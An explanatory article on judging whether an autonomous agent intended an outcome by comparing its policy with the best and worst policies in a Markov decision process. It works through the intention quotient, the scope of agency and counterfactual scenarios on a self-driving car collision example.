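# Optimal behaviour as evidence of intent: comparing what an agent did with the best policy for a goal

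## Intent, policies and the best achievable outcome

An observer who cannot see into an agent's mind can still judge how well its conduct served an outcome it brought about. The observer compares what the agent did with what it would have done if it had wanted that outcome as much as possible and had known exactly how to achieve it. A close match may be evidence that the agent intended the outcome. People disagree about how strong this evidence is and whether a match is evidence at all without further facts.

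Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and a log shows its position and speed in the seconds before the impact. The car may have been driving at the pedestrian, it may have been careless and driven too fast for a crosswalk without aiming to hit anyone, or it may have been unlucky, driving as well as any car could when someone stepped out too late for the brakes to help. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) works through a case of this kind. It argues that the distinction matters in practice because the makers of a machine that harms people intentionally should plausibly face a higher standard of accountability than the makers of one that harms them through carelessness or bad luck.

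Four words need fixing before the comparison can start. To intend an outcome is to act in order to bring it about. To foresee an outcome is only to expect that one's action will produce it, as a driver in heavy rain expects to splash people on the pavement without driving in order to splash them. An agent is negligent when it takes less care than it should and causes a harm it was not aiming at. An accident is a harm that comes about although the agent aimed at nothing of the sort and took proper care. (The law divides fault more finely than this.)

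None of these definitions requires the agent to be conscious. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier paper, sets aside the debate about machine consciousness and free will and uses "intention" only to mean the state of the world that an agent plans towards.

### Intentions that an investigator can read, and policies without any

The question is nearly trivial for machines built on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. The model began in philosophy, with Michael Bratman's description of people as planning agents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, traces it from his work into logic and then into programming. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalised the model in logic in 1991. According to *Modelling Bushfire Evacuation Behaviours* (2019), they had conceded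 by 1995 that the formal theory was poorly suited to practical computing, and they proposed a simpler architecture that later programming languages adopted. A BDI agent stores beliefs about the world, which may be false, and has desires, which may conflict with one another. It forms intentions from the desires it believes are achievable. These intentions are plans of action that it has committed to carrying out.

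The program stores the commitment in a definite place. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent has a library of plans, selects one that suits its current goals and beliefs, and puts it into an "intention base", which holds the plans it has adopted and partly executed. If the car ran on such a program, an investigator could inspect the intention base from one second before the impact. A plan for delivering a parcel, with "cross the junction" as its current step, would suggest that the car did not intend the collision, while a plan whose goal was to strike the pedestrian would show that it did. The labels might mislead, since a programmer could write "deliver parcel" above a set of steps that steer at people, but the investigator could read the steps too.

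A modern driving agent has nothing comparable. Its developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. The result is typically a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs an action. Training may have produced something inside the network that works like a goal, but it isn't written anywhere in the code. As Cano Córdoba and colleagues put it, intentions are not explicitly present in such models.

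The investigator still has the network. She can present it with any situation, including ones that never arose on the day, and record which action it selects, which is far more than a court can do with a human driver. She can therefore look for the answer in the agent's decisions, provided she knows what a car trying to cause a collision would do. Cano Córdoba and colleagues borrow from Rao and Georgeff the idea that an intention is a set of states that the agent has committed to reaching. An agent with such a commitment and perfect knowledge of its surroundings would act to make reaching those states as probable as possible. Checking an actual agent against that standard requires a model from which the highest achievable probability can be calculated.

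### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a transition function *P*, where *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. For each action available in a state, these probabilities add up to 1. A state stands for "one way the world can exist", in the words of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, and must include everything the agent could use in deciding. For the car, that means at least its own position and speed, the pedestrian's position and the condition of the road. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so if some of the history matters, such as whether the pedestrian has already hesitated, the modeller must include it in the state.

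Only the agent makes choices in this model. The transition probabilities cover everything outside the car's control, including skidding tyres and the pedestrian's next step. Cano Córdoba and colleagues justify modelling people this way by arguing that, when studying one agent, it makes no difference whether others follow a sophisticated plan or move at random, as long as the probabilities are accurate.

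A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. It may also choose between actions at random or take earlier events into account, but neither is needed here. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that a policy without memory or randomness is sufficient when the aim is to make reaching some set of states as likely or as unlikely as possible.

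The target event is the outcome that the agent may have intended, written as a set of states. Here, it is every state in which the car and pedestrian collide. The trace is the sequence of states that led up to the event. Unlike a policy, a trace covers only the states that the agent entered on one occasion.

### Working backwards from the collision

Four states are enough to show the calculation. In *Far*, the car is some way from the crosswalk and a pedestrian is about to step out. In *Near*, the car is close and the pedestrian is on the road. *Collision* and *Clear* are the two ways it can end. In *Far* and *Near* the car can brake or accelerate, with these invented probabilities:

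| State | Action | Probability of each next state |
|---|---|---|
| Far | brake | Near 0.3, Clear 0.7 |
| Far | accelerate | Near 0.8, Clear 0.2 |
| Near | brake | Collision 0.2, Clear 0.8 |
| Near | accelerate | Collision 0.9, Clear 0.1 |

(Accelerating in *Far* sometimes ends well because the car gets past before the pedestrian leaves the kerb.)

P_max is the highest probability of a collision that any policy can achieve from a given state, and P_min is the lowest. The calculation starts from the final states. Both probabilities are 1 in *Collision*, because the collision has happened, and 0 in *Clear*, because it can no longer happen.

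In *Near*, one step earlier, braking leads to a collision with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and accelerating leads to one with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The policy that makes a collision most likely accelerates, so P_max in *Near* is 0.9, and the policy that makes one least likely brakes, so P_min is 0.2.

To find P_max in *Far*, suppose that the car will do the worst thing if it gets to *Near*, where the probability of a collision is then 0.9. Braking in *Far* gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and accelerating gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so P_max is the larger figure, 0.72. To find P_min, suppose that the car will do the best thing in *Near*, where the probability is then 0.2. Braking in *Far* gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and accelerating gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so P_min is 0.06. The chance of a collision from *Far* therefore ranges from 6% to 72%, depending on the car's choices.

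The rule behind these steps is the Bellman equation. For any state *s* in which the event is still open,

P_max(*s*) = the maximum, over the available actions *a*, of Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · P_max(*s′*),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s′*. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives P_min. For the probability under the agent's own policy, P_agent, there is nothing to maximise: one puts in whichever action the agent in fact takes in each state.

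With two choices in each of two states there are only four policies, so it is possible to check the result by listing them all:

| Action in Far | Action in Near | Probability of a collision from Far |
|---|---|---|
| accelerate | accelerate | 0.72 |
| brake | accelerate | 0.27 |
| accelerate | brake | 0.16 |
| brake | brake | 0.06 |

All four policies can produce the same trace of states (*Far*, *Near*, *Collision*). A car that brakes at every opportunity still hits the pedestrian six times in a hundred, and when it does, bad luck is the natural explanation. A car that speeds up on the approach and brakes only when the pedestrian is in front of it looks careless, but its collision probability of 0.16 is much closer to the lowest achievable value than to the highest. A car that accelerates in both states makes a collision as likely as it can. The trace alone doesn't distinguish these cases,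 so the investigator also needs the policy.

Listing every policy quickly becomes impossible as the number of states grows. The crosswalk model built by Cano Córdoba and colleagues has about 120,000 states. Their car can brake, accelerate or coast in each one, so the number of possible policies has more than 57,000 digits. Working backwards avoids listing them because it only has to compare the actions within each state.

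In real models, states can also lead back to themselves. Suppose the road is icy and braking in *Near* now gives a collision with probability 0.1, a safe end with probability 0.4, and otherwise leaves the car in *Near*, where it brakes again. The value of *Near* under braking then depends on itself and satisfies *x* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*, so *x* = 0.2. For large models, the usual method is value iteration, which starts from a guess of 0 and applies the equation repeatedly. Here it gives 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and so on towards 0.2.

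The result also depends on which policies the investigator includes in the comparison. If P_min ranges over every conceivable policy, it includes a car that stays stopped whenever there is a crosswalk somewhere ahead, and any normal driver looks dangerous compared with that car. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore limit the comparison to a chosen set of policies, excluding cars that stop when no other road user is nearby. This limit can raise P_min or lower P_max, but never the reverse. Because P_agent doesn't change, the same car may then look closer to the optimum or further from it.

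### Probabilistic model checking

Software can already perform these calculations on large models, using a technique called probabilistic model checking. The program takes a model that includes chance and a precisely stated property, and computes the probability that the property holds. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date the technique to the 1980s, when the main aim was to verify that randomised algorithms worked correctly. Engineers have since used it on communication protocols, airbags and pacemakers, with tools such as PRISM and Storm. They usually compute maxima and minima for reasons unrelated to intent. In security work, for instance, the choices in the model represent an attacker's possible moves, and the maximum shows the worst the attacker could do. An inquiry into intent instead measures one particular policy against the maximum.

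*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method on a larger scale to First Orchard, a children's board game in which players roll a die to gather fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. The players have a real choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them take any fruit. The model has around 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.63. In a smaller version of the game, Storm chooses between two fruits in the same way as the car's two actions were compared above. Taking one fruit leaves a 19/24 chance of winning (about 0.79), and taking the other leaves a 20/27 chance (about 0.74).

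Volk and colleagues then hold the winning policy fixed and consider an event it was not built to bring about, picking all the cherries before the raven arrives. The winning policy achieves this with probability 0.77 (P_agent), while a policy designed for the cherries alone achieves it with probability 0.91 (P_max). The gap is a sign that the player wants something other than cherries alone, although 0.77 is still high because nobody can win the game without picking every cherry.

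In the same tutorial, Volk and colleagues allow the probability of each face of the die to differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36. The best achievable chance of winning can then lie anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80, and they find that this small change in the die matters much more than how the player plays. An investigator who is slightly wrong about how pedestrians behave could similarly misjudge the best outcome the car could have achieved.

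### Four views of what the comparison shows

Suppose that the model is right and that the car is the one that accelerates in both states, so its P_agent equals P_max. People who accept these numbers still disagree about what to conclude. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat closeness to the optimum as graded evidence of intent, measured by a quotient that runs from 0 at P_min to 1 at P_max, but they do not call it proof. A stronger view is that efficient action towards an outcome is enough to show that the outcome was the agent's purpose. Others give optimality weight only to the extent that the supposed aim explains the behaviour better than rival aims do, and a car in a hurry might also accelerate in both states. Still others judge intent by what would change the agent's choice, so they would need to know whether the car would still have accelerated if doing so had made a collision no more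 likely.

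## Near-optimal decisions as graded evidence of intent

Cano Córdoba and colleagues first consider a perfectly informed agent. If it has committed itself to the target event, P_agent must equal P_max in every state. Their strict definition tests for this equality. An agent shows evidence of intentional behaviour towards the event in a given state if no policy under comparison would make the event more likely from that state. Otherwise, it shows evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

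A perfectly informed agent that wanted the event above all would never settle for less than the maximum, so a shortfall rules the intention out. Reaching the maximum doesn't establish the intention, because an agent with some other aim might make the same choices. The paper calls optimality evidence because one would expect it from an agent that had the intention.

Only one of the four crosswalk policies, accelerating in both states, passes the test in both. The car that brakes in *Far* and accelerates in *Near* passes in *Near*, where its collision probability equals the maximum of 0.9, but fails in *Far*, where its collision probability is 0.27 and the maximum is 0.72.

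### Plans and optimal policies

Simari and Parsons (2011) had already developed an idea close to the strict definition. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, they showed how to extract a set of intentions from an MDP policy and a policy from a set of intentions. They were comparing two ways of building agents, not studying blame. In tests on a simulated world called TileWorld, MDP agents did better when the world was small but lost this advantage once it was too large to solve the MDP exactly.

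Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, treat a plan as a sequence of actions for reaching the state that the agent intends. A plan "obeys" a policy if both specify the same action at every state along the planned route. Their central claim is that the most valuable plan always obeys the optimal policy.

The proof begins with a world in which every action has one certain outcome. The optimal policy leads to the best goal by the best route. A BDI agent that always adopts the most rewarding intention, and then the most rewarding plan for it, takes the same route to the same goal, provided it breaks ties the same way as the policy. Simari and Parsons extend this to uncertain outcomes by having the BDI agent choose its intention and its plan by expected utility. For agents that can't observe the state directly, they replace each state with a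 probability distribution over states, and the same argument holds.

This gives the strict definition some support. An agent that has an explicit intention and plans for it perfectly behaves like an optimal policy, so an observer who finds an optimal policy has found the behaviour that such an intention would produce. But the proofs require the policy to be optimal. Simari and Parsons also describe how to derive plans from an arbitrary policy by following it from the current state, assuming that every action has its most likely outcome, and taking the first local peak in value as the intention. They point out that these plans are not guaranteed to be optimal. The procedure also doesn't measure how strongly the behaviour supports the inferred intention. Cano Córdoba and colleagues regard the 2011 mapping as the closest earlier work but depart from it because it holds only for optimal policies,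 which few real agents have.

### Why an agent may miss the optimum it aims at

Even a small departure from the optimal policy fails the strict test. Suppose a car always accelerates in *Far*, but in *Near* it accelerates 99 times in 100 and brakes once. Its chance of a collision from *Far* is 0.714, compared with a maximum of 0.72. Under the strict test, it is in the same class as the car that always brakes.

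No agent in a complex environment has the perfect knowledge that the test presupposes. Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention imprecise sensors, hidden parts of the scene, limited computing power and mistaken assumptions about what other road users will do. The later doctoral thesis groups the reasons an agent may miss the optimum into unfinished training, competing goals and a wrong model of the world.

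Reinforcement learning improves a policy gradually, and developers may stop before it has converged. A car that received rewards for collisions might have learned to accelerate in situations it met thousands of times but still brake in one it met twice. More training doesn't remove the effect of competing goals, however. If the same car also received rewards for keeping its bodywork intact, it would accept a lower chance of a collision in exchange for a gentler one.

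Either the car's model or the investigator's can be wrong. The car may have trained in a simulator whose pedestrians don't move as real ones do. Or it may have trained in a continuous world that the investigator then divides into discrete states, losing fine detail that the car was using. Small errors have a limited effect. Suppose the car's estimate of the collision probability is off by at most 0.02 for each action. It can then prefer the wrong action only if the two true probabilities differ by at most 0.04, since a larger difference would outweigh the errors. Losses of up to 0.04 per decision can still add up over several decisions.

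That is a good argument for tolerating small departures, but only small ones. A car that wants a collision but cares more about looking careful on the approach would brake in *Far* and accelerate in *Near*, and its collision probability of 0.27 is far below the maximum. The graded approach works best when the target event dominates the agent's other goals, the agent's training was nearly complete and its model was nearly right. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave the analysis of several conflicting intentions to future work.

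### The intention quotient and the scope of agency

To relax the test, they measure how much of the distance from P_min to P_max the agent's policy covers. The intention quotient at a state *s* is

ρ(*s*) = (P_agent(*s*) − P_min(*s*)) / (P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*)).

The score is 0 for a policy that makes the event as unlikely as any policy could, and 1 for a policy that makes it as likely as any could. The raw probability would be a poor substitute because it doesn't show what other policies could have achieved. A car with a collision probability of 0.41 was driving almost as safely as possible if no policy could have brought the figure below 0.40. A car with a probability of 0.05 was driving as dangerously as possible if a careful driver would have had no collisions and no policy could have exceeded 0.05.

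The denominator is the scope of agency,

σ(*s*) = P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*).

Cano Córdoba and colleagues give the method two guiding principles, that the agent came close to maximising the probability of the event and that it could have behaved otherwise. The quotient measures only the first, so they also report the scope of agency. If the scope is 1, the agent can guarantee the event or guarantee its absence, and if it is close to 0, the outcome hardly depends on the agent.

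Another reason to want both is that small errors in the estimated probabilities change the quotient more when the agent had less influence over the outcome. In a state with P_min 0.40, P_agent 0.41 and P_max 0.50, the quotient is 0.01/0.10 = 0.10. If the model understates the agent's collision probability and the true figure is 0.44, the quotient rises to 0.40. In a state with P_min 0.1, P_agent 0.7 and P_max 0.9, the same error of 0.03 moves the quotient only from 0.75 to 0.79.

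The scope of agency is used as a measure of confidence, but it isn't a confidence level in the statistical sense. It is computed from the same model as the quotient, so if the model misdescribes how pedestrians behave, the computed scope may be large but wrong.

### From a state to a trace

An investigator usually has a whole sequence of states to judge. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the scope of agency of a trace as the plain average of σ(*s*) over its states. For the quotient of a trace they take a weighted average, in which each state counts in proportion to its scope of agency:

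ρ(trace) = Σ σ(*s*) · ρ(*s*) / Σ σ(*s*).

The formula simplifies. By definition, ρ(*s*) is P_agent − P_min divided by σ(*s*), so multiplying it by σ(*s*) cancels the division and leaves P_agent − P_min. Therefore

ρ(trace) = Σ (P_agent(*s*) − P_min(*s*)) / Σ (P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*)).

The trace quotient is the total amount by which the agent's policy raised the probability of the event above the minimum, divided by the total amount by which any policy could have raised it. A state with no scope of agency, whose own quotient would be zero divided by zero, adds nothing to either total.

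The two states above can serve as a short trace:

| | P_min | P_agent | P_max | Scope of agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| State 2 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The plain mean of the two quotients is about 0.43, which suggests the agent had no strong leaning either way. The weighted result is (0.60 + 0.01)/(0.80 + 0.10) = 0.61/0.90, or about 0.68. It is higher because the agent strongly favoured the event in the state where its choices mattered, while its restraint in the state where they hardly mattered gets little weight. The mean scope of agency is 0.45.

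Weighting also fixes the numerical problem. An error of 0.03 in P_agent in either state now changes the result by 0.03/0.90, or about 0.03.

The states of a trace are not independent pieces of evidence, however. P_agent in an early state depends on what the agent would do in all the later ones, so a single late decision can affect every term in the sum. Here is how the four crosswalk policies score along the two states before the collision:

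| Action in Far | Action in Near | Quotient in Far | Quotient in Near | Quotient of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | accelerate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| brake | accelerate | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| accelerate | brake | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| brake | brake | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The car in the second row slows down on the approach and then accelerates once the pedestrian is in front of it. Many people would find this the most sinister pattern after the one in the first row, but the earlier braking lowers the car's average to 0.67.

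The thesis contains a further test that takes the order of events into account. It builds on the work of the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who described an intention as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is out of reach. In the quantitative version, an agent is committed to an event if, from some point in the trace onwards, its quotient stays above a chosen level in every state where the event is still possible and not yet practically certain. The car that brakes and then accelerates meets this condition from *Near* onwards. (As written, the definition needs a small repair. Every trace that ends in a collision satisfies it at the last state, where the collision has already happened and there is nothing left to check, so the committed stretch should have to include at least one state in which the outcome was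 open.)

### Thresholds and the verdict of "not enough evidence"

To turn the two numbers into a verdict, the investigator fixes three thresholds: a lower and an upper one for the quotient, and one for the scope of agency. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5 in their driving experiment. The possible verdicts for a trace are then these:

| Mean scope of agency | Quotient of the trace | Verdict |
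|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | at least 0.75 | evidence of intentional behaviour |
| at least 0.5 | at most 0.25 | evidence of non-intentional behaviour |
| at least 0.5 | between 0.25 and 0.75 | not enough evidence |
| below 0.5 | any | not enough evidence |

The two-state trace gets no verdict, as its quotient of 0.68 and mean scope of agency of 0.45 are both below their thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5. The four crosswalk policies have a mean scope of agency of 0.68. The car that always accelerates shows evidence of intentional behaviour, the car that brakes and then accelerates gets no verdict, and the other two show evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

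The strict definition allowed only two verdicts, and anything below the maximum counted against intent. Raising the upper threshold to 1 restores the strict standard for a finding of intent. Lowering it allows for more imperfection in the agent, but also means finding intent in more agents that had no such aim. When the evidence is insufficient, the same policy is measured again in counterfactual scenarios where the agent may have had more influence over the outcome.

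The thesis describes the threshold values as "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that all parties agree on thresholds in advance, with stricter ones where the law demands stronger proof. The quotient measures how far along a scale the policy lies, so a value of 0.75 doesn't mean there is a 75% probability that the agent intended the event. Estimating that probability would require knowing how often agents without the intention score as high.

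The agency threshold also has a drawback when an event is unlikely whatever the agent does. If even the best marksman would hit a distant target only one time in ten, the scope of agency is at most 0.1, and the verdict is "not enough evidence" even for someone who aims at it perfectly. A lower threshold would include this case, but also others in which a small error in the model can greatly change the quotient.

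A smaller question is whether the trace should include the collision. In their formal set-up, Cano Córdoba and colleagues end the trace in the target event, but in their traffic example they describe it as the states before the collision. The agent cannot alter a collision that has happened, so that last state has a scope of agency of 0. Including it leaves the quotient unchanged but lowers the mean scope for the crosswalk from 0.68 to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, even the car that accelerates at every opportunity would then get no verdict. In a trace of fifty states, the difference would be negligible.

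### Which policies to compare the agent with

Because P_min and P_max depend on the comparison policies, so does the quotient, and a single unsuitable policy can change the verdict.

Suppose a car is on a busy street where people step out without warning. Any policy that keeps the car moving has a collision probability between 0.40 and 0.50, and this car's probability is 0.41. Compared with other moving cars, it has a quotient of 0.10 and a scope of agency of 0.10, which are too low to be evidence that it intends to collide. If the comparison also includes a car that stops and stays stopped, with a collision probability of 0, then P_min falls to 0, the quotient rises to 0.41/0.50 = 0.82, and the scope of agency rises to 0.50. Both figures now reach the thresholds for evidence of intentional behaviour, although the car drives as it did before and is almost as safe as a moving car can be.

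To rule out such comparisons, Cano Córdoba and colleagues let a policy in their experiment stop the car only when a pedestrian is within 15 metres.

Removing dangerous policies from the set has the opposite effect. If the investigator removes every crosswalk policy that accelerates in *Near*, reasoning that no ordinary driver would do that, P_max from *Far* drops from 0.72 to 0.16. The careless car, which accelerates on the approach and brakes in front of the pedestrian, is then the most dangerous one left, and its quotient in *Far* rises from 0.15 to 1. The agency threshold prevents a finding of intent here because the scope of agency has shrunk from 0.66 to 0.10. The threshold did not protect against the effect of including the stationary car, because that car widened the scope.

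The set must contain the agent's own policy, as the thesis requires. Otherwise the quotient can exceed 1, the top of the scale. For example, under the same restriction, the car that accelerates in both states would have a quotient in *Far* of 0.66/0.10 = 6.6.

The kind of restriction also affects how the investigator can calculate the best policy. A ban on stopping while the road is clear only removes an action from some states, so the investigator can still work backwards from the collision. A requirement that the car complete its journey in ten minutes on average makes the choices in different states depend on each other, so picking the best action in each state separately may produce a policy that breaks the rule.

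Investigators can't settle who belongs in the comparison by purely technical means. An investigator who excludes cars that crawl past every school has decided that drivers needn't go that slowly. This is a judgement about reasonable care, and the investigator makes it before computing any number.

### Avoidance, memory and randomness

One could equally ask whether the agent was trying to avoid the event. The thesis works this out and finds that it requires no new calculation. The probability of avoiding the event is 1 minus the probability of reaching it, so the best policy for avoidance is the one that gives P_min, and the worst is the one that gives P_max. The scope of agency is therefore the same, and the quotient for avoidance is

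((1 − P_agent) − (1 − P_max)) / (P_max − P_min) = (P_max − P_agent) / (P_max − P_min) = 1 − ρ.

A car with a quotient of 0.68 for a collision has a quotient of 0.32 for avoiding one.

Because of this symmetry, with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, any agent that shows "evidence of non-intentional behaviour" for an event also shows evidence of intentionally avoiding it. The careless car has a quotient of 0.07 for the collision and thus 0.93 for avoiding it, even though it speeds towards a crosswalk. An agent that doesn't care whether the event happens can score low or high, depending on how its other goals affect the event. The thesis associates recklessness and negligence with quotients in the middle range, especially in counterfactual scenarios, but the careless car shows that an agent with a low quotient can also be reckless or negligent.

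So far each policy has picked one fixed action for each state. The definitions also apply to agents that remember earlier events or choose at random. P_min and P_max don't change, because a policy with neither memory nor randomness can always achieve them. Only P_agent takes more work to compute. If the agent's memory can be in one of μ conditions, the investigator has to track every combination of world state and memory condition. According to Cano Córdoba and colleagues, this takes μ times as much computation as the simple case. For a car that remembers only whether it has already braked, μ is 2.

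Randomness in the agent's choices causes little trouble if the investigator knows the probabilities. A car that accelerates in *Near* half the time has a collision probability there of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and a quotient of 0.5. If she doesn't know the probabilities, she has to put the agent in the same state repeatedly and count how often it takes each action. After 100 trials in *Near*, her estimate of the quotient would have a standard error of about 0.05. That is tolerable for one state, but she would have to repeat the trials for every state that matters to the outcome.

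### What the authors claim

The case for treating near-optimality as evidence of intent rests on a view of planning taken from Bratman and from Cohen and Levesque, that an agent with limited resources has to plan towards a goal to achieve it reliably. The paper also holds that a trained network plans implicitly. A high quotient means little when the agent has little influence, because many policies then come close to the optimum. Few do when the agent has a lot of influence over many states. If a trace passes through ten states with three actions each, and only one action in each state serves the event, a policy drawn at random would choose all ten correctly about once in 59,000 times. The simplest explanation for behaviour that fits an outcome so closely is often that the agent was aiming at it.

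Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only that near-optimal decisions provide "incomplete evidence of intentional behavior", for two reasons. Their method works in a setting governed by chance, where an agent may come close to the optimum by accident. It also leaves out what the agent believed, and an agent that intends an event must believe that its actions are a good way to bring it about.

The investigator uses the MDP in place of the agent's actual beliefs, as if the agent had known what the model contains. The paper connects this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's "principle of charity", which holds that an interpreter must assume an agent is broadly rational and mostly right about its surroundings in order to infer what it wants from its behaviour. The paper contrasts this with the view that the agent's own reasoning is enough to explain what it does, which some of the same researchers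 have pursued in separate work.

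## A pedestrian collision analysed with counterfactual scenarios

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried their method on one invented accident, in which a car approaching a crosswalk hits a pedestrian who has started to cross. A truck parked nearby blocks the car's view, and cold weather has made part of the road slippery, which makes braking less effective.

### The street as a model

The modelled street is 60 m long and 15 m wide, with positions in whole metres. The car's position across the street ranges from 3 m to 13 m, and its speed is a whole number from 0 to 5 m/s (18 km/h). At each step on a dry surface, accelerating adds 1 or 2 m/s, braking removes 1 or 2, and coasting either keeps the speed or loses 1. On the slippery stretch, accelerating and braking may also have no effect. The pedestrian moves one metre in any direction or stands still, and is more likely to use the crosswalk and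 keep out of the car's way.

A state consists of these positions, the car's speed, and conditions that stay the same throughout the accident, such as how slippery the road is and whether the truck is there. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions (possible steps from one state to another). According to the thesis, a single calculation on the model generally takes less than a second. The comparison policies are those described earlier, which may stop the car only when a pedestrian is within 15 m.

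The truck's role in the calculation is less clear. A policy in an MDP selects actions based on the whole state, including the pedestrian's position, so a truck that only hid the pedestrian would leave P_min and P_max unchanged. Yet the thesis lists removing the truck among the changes that increase the scope of agency. The truck must affect the model in some other way, perhaps by changing how the pedestrian moves, but neither the paper nor the thesis explains how.

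The printed definition of a collision also has a problem. In the conference proceedings, Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a collision whenever the car and the pedestrian are within 5 m of each other along the street *or* within 5 m across it. Taken literally, a car 8 m across the street would count as colliding with anyone between 3 m and 13 m across, even someone 50 m up the road. Nobody could then cross without a collision, whatever the car did, and the car's scope of agency would be close to zero whenever someone crossed. The experiment reports average scopes of 0.5 and above, so the program probably used "and", although the thesis still has "or" two years later.

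Even with "and", a car that stops 4 m short of a pedestrian counts as having hit them, so the experiment measures something closer to coming dangerously near a pedestrian than to hitting one.

### No verdict on the accident itself

The actual trace has six states, over which the car's policy has an intention quotient of 0.73 and a mean scope of agency of 0.18. Since the quotient of a trace is a ratio of totals, these figures imply that the policy made a collision about 13 percentage points more likely, on average, than the safest comparison policy would have. The most dangerous policy could have made it 18 points more likely.

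With a threshold of 0.5 for the scope of agency, the result is "not enough evidence". Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to the low scope, but the quotient is also just below the 0.75 required to find intent.

A slippery road would probably have this effect. Suppose ice in the four-state crosswalk model raises the probability of a collision when the car brakes in *Near* from 0.2 to 0.8, while the probability when it accelerates stays at 0.9. The difference between a car that brakes and one that accelerates shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1, and a modest error in the model could account for all of the remaining difference. To tell the two cars apart, the investigator would want to know what each would have done on a dry road.

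### Constructing counterfactual scenarios

The counterfactual scenarios are traces close to the actual one. Cano Córdoba and colleagues give three ways to find them, each needing less expert help than the last.

The most laborious method is to have an expert ask questions, such as what would have happened if the car had been going more slowly, the pedestrian had been visible sooner, or the road had been in a different condition. Someone then has to turn each question into a trace in the model.

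The experiment used a more automatic method. The investigator chooses which state variables are worth changing and how far each may move from its actual value. The positions of pedestrians behind the car, for example, are not worth changing because they do not affect the collision. A program then searches for traces that have the new values, are possible in the model and still end in the target event.

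The paper and the thesis differ in which variables they change. The paper includes the car's position and speed, but its formula gives each changed variable a single value for the whole trace, which makes no sense for a moving car. The thesis instead keeps positions and speeds unchanged and varies only the fixed background conditions, as the experiment had done from the start. This approach can show how the car would have behaved in the same positions on a drier road, but an expert is still needed to work out what would have happened if the car had been going more slowly.

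If nobody can say which variables matter, the investigator can measure the distance between states and accept any possible trace that stays within a chosen distance of the actual one at every step. Some models have a natural distance. For others, the investigator can use "bisimulation distances", which treat two states as close when their actions lead to similar places with similar probabilities. Cano Córdoba and colleagues warn that these distances take a lot of computation and are hard to explain. The difficulty of explaining them would be awkward in an inquiry, where the other side can ask why a scenario counts as similar.

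Requiring each generated trace to still end in a collision restricts which states the investigator examines. It excludes occasions when the car could easily have hit someone and didn't, which would be some of the best evidence that it wasn't aiming to hit anyone. The requirement doesn't directly raise the quotient, because P_agent in each state depends on what could happen from there, not on how the trace turned out.

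The experiment restricts the scenarios further by copying the positions and speeds from the actual trace, so every scenario is the same six-step approach to the same pedestrian under different conditions. The method therefore shows how the policy responds to ice, a parked truck and a bolder pedestrian, but provides little evidence of how the car drives elsewhere on the street.

### Adding scenarios in batches of five

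The investigator starts by adding five scenarios to the actual trace and averaging both measures over all six. If the averages don't support a verdict, she adds another five and tries again, until she reaches a verdict or a fixed limit, which was 100 traces in the experiment. Cano Córdoba and colleagues drew the scenarios from these ranges:

| Condition | Actual accident | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slippery stretch | 20 m | 10 to 30 m |
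| End of the slippery stretch | 45 m | 35 to 55 m |
| Strength of the slipperiness (1 = none) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Pedestrian's disregard for the car (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Truck blocking the view | yes | yes or no |

(The paper calls the fourth condition a "hesitancy factor", although a higher value means a bolder pedestrian.)

They repeated the whole procedure five times. The figures after the first row are averages over those runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

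| Traces | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the actual trace) | 0.73 | 0.18 | |
| 6 | 0.78 (0.03) | 0.33 (0.02) | 53 (16) |
| 11 | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.44 (0.03) | 147 (42) |
| 16 | 0.83 (0.02) | 0.48 (0.01) | 227 (32) |
| 21 | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.50 (0.01) | 318 (64) |

With 21 traces, Cano Córdoba and colleagues conclude that there is evidence of intentional behaviour. The average quotient had already passed 0.75 with the first batch, so the other fifteen scenarios were needed only to raise the scope of agency. The scope barely reached its threshold, and its average of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01 suggests that some of the five runs may still have been slightly below it. With a threshold of 0.6, there would have been no verdict at this point.

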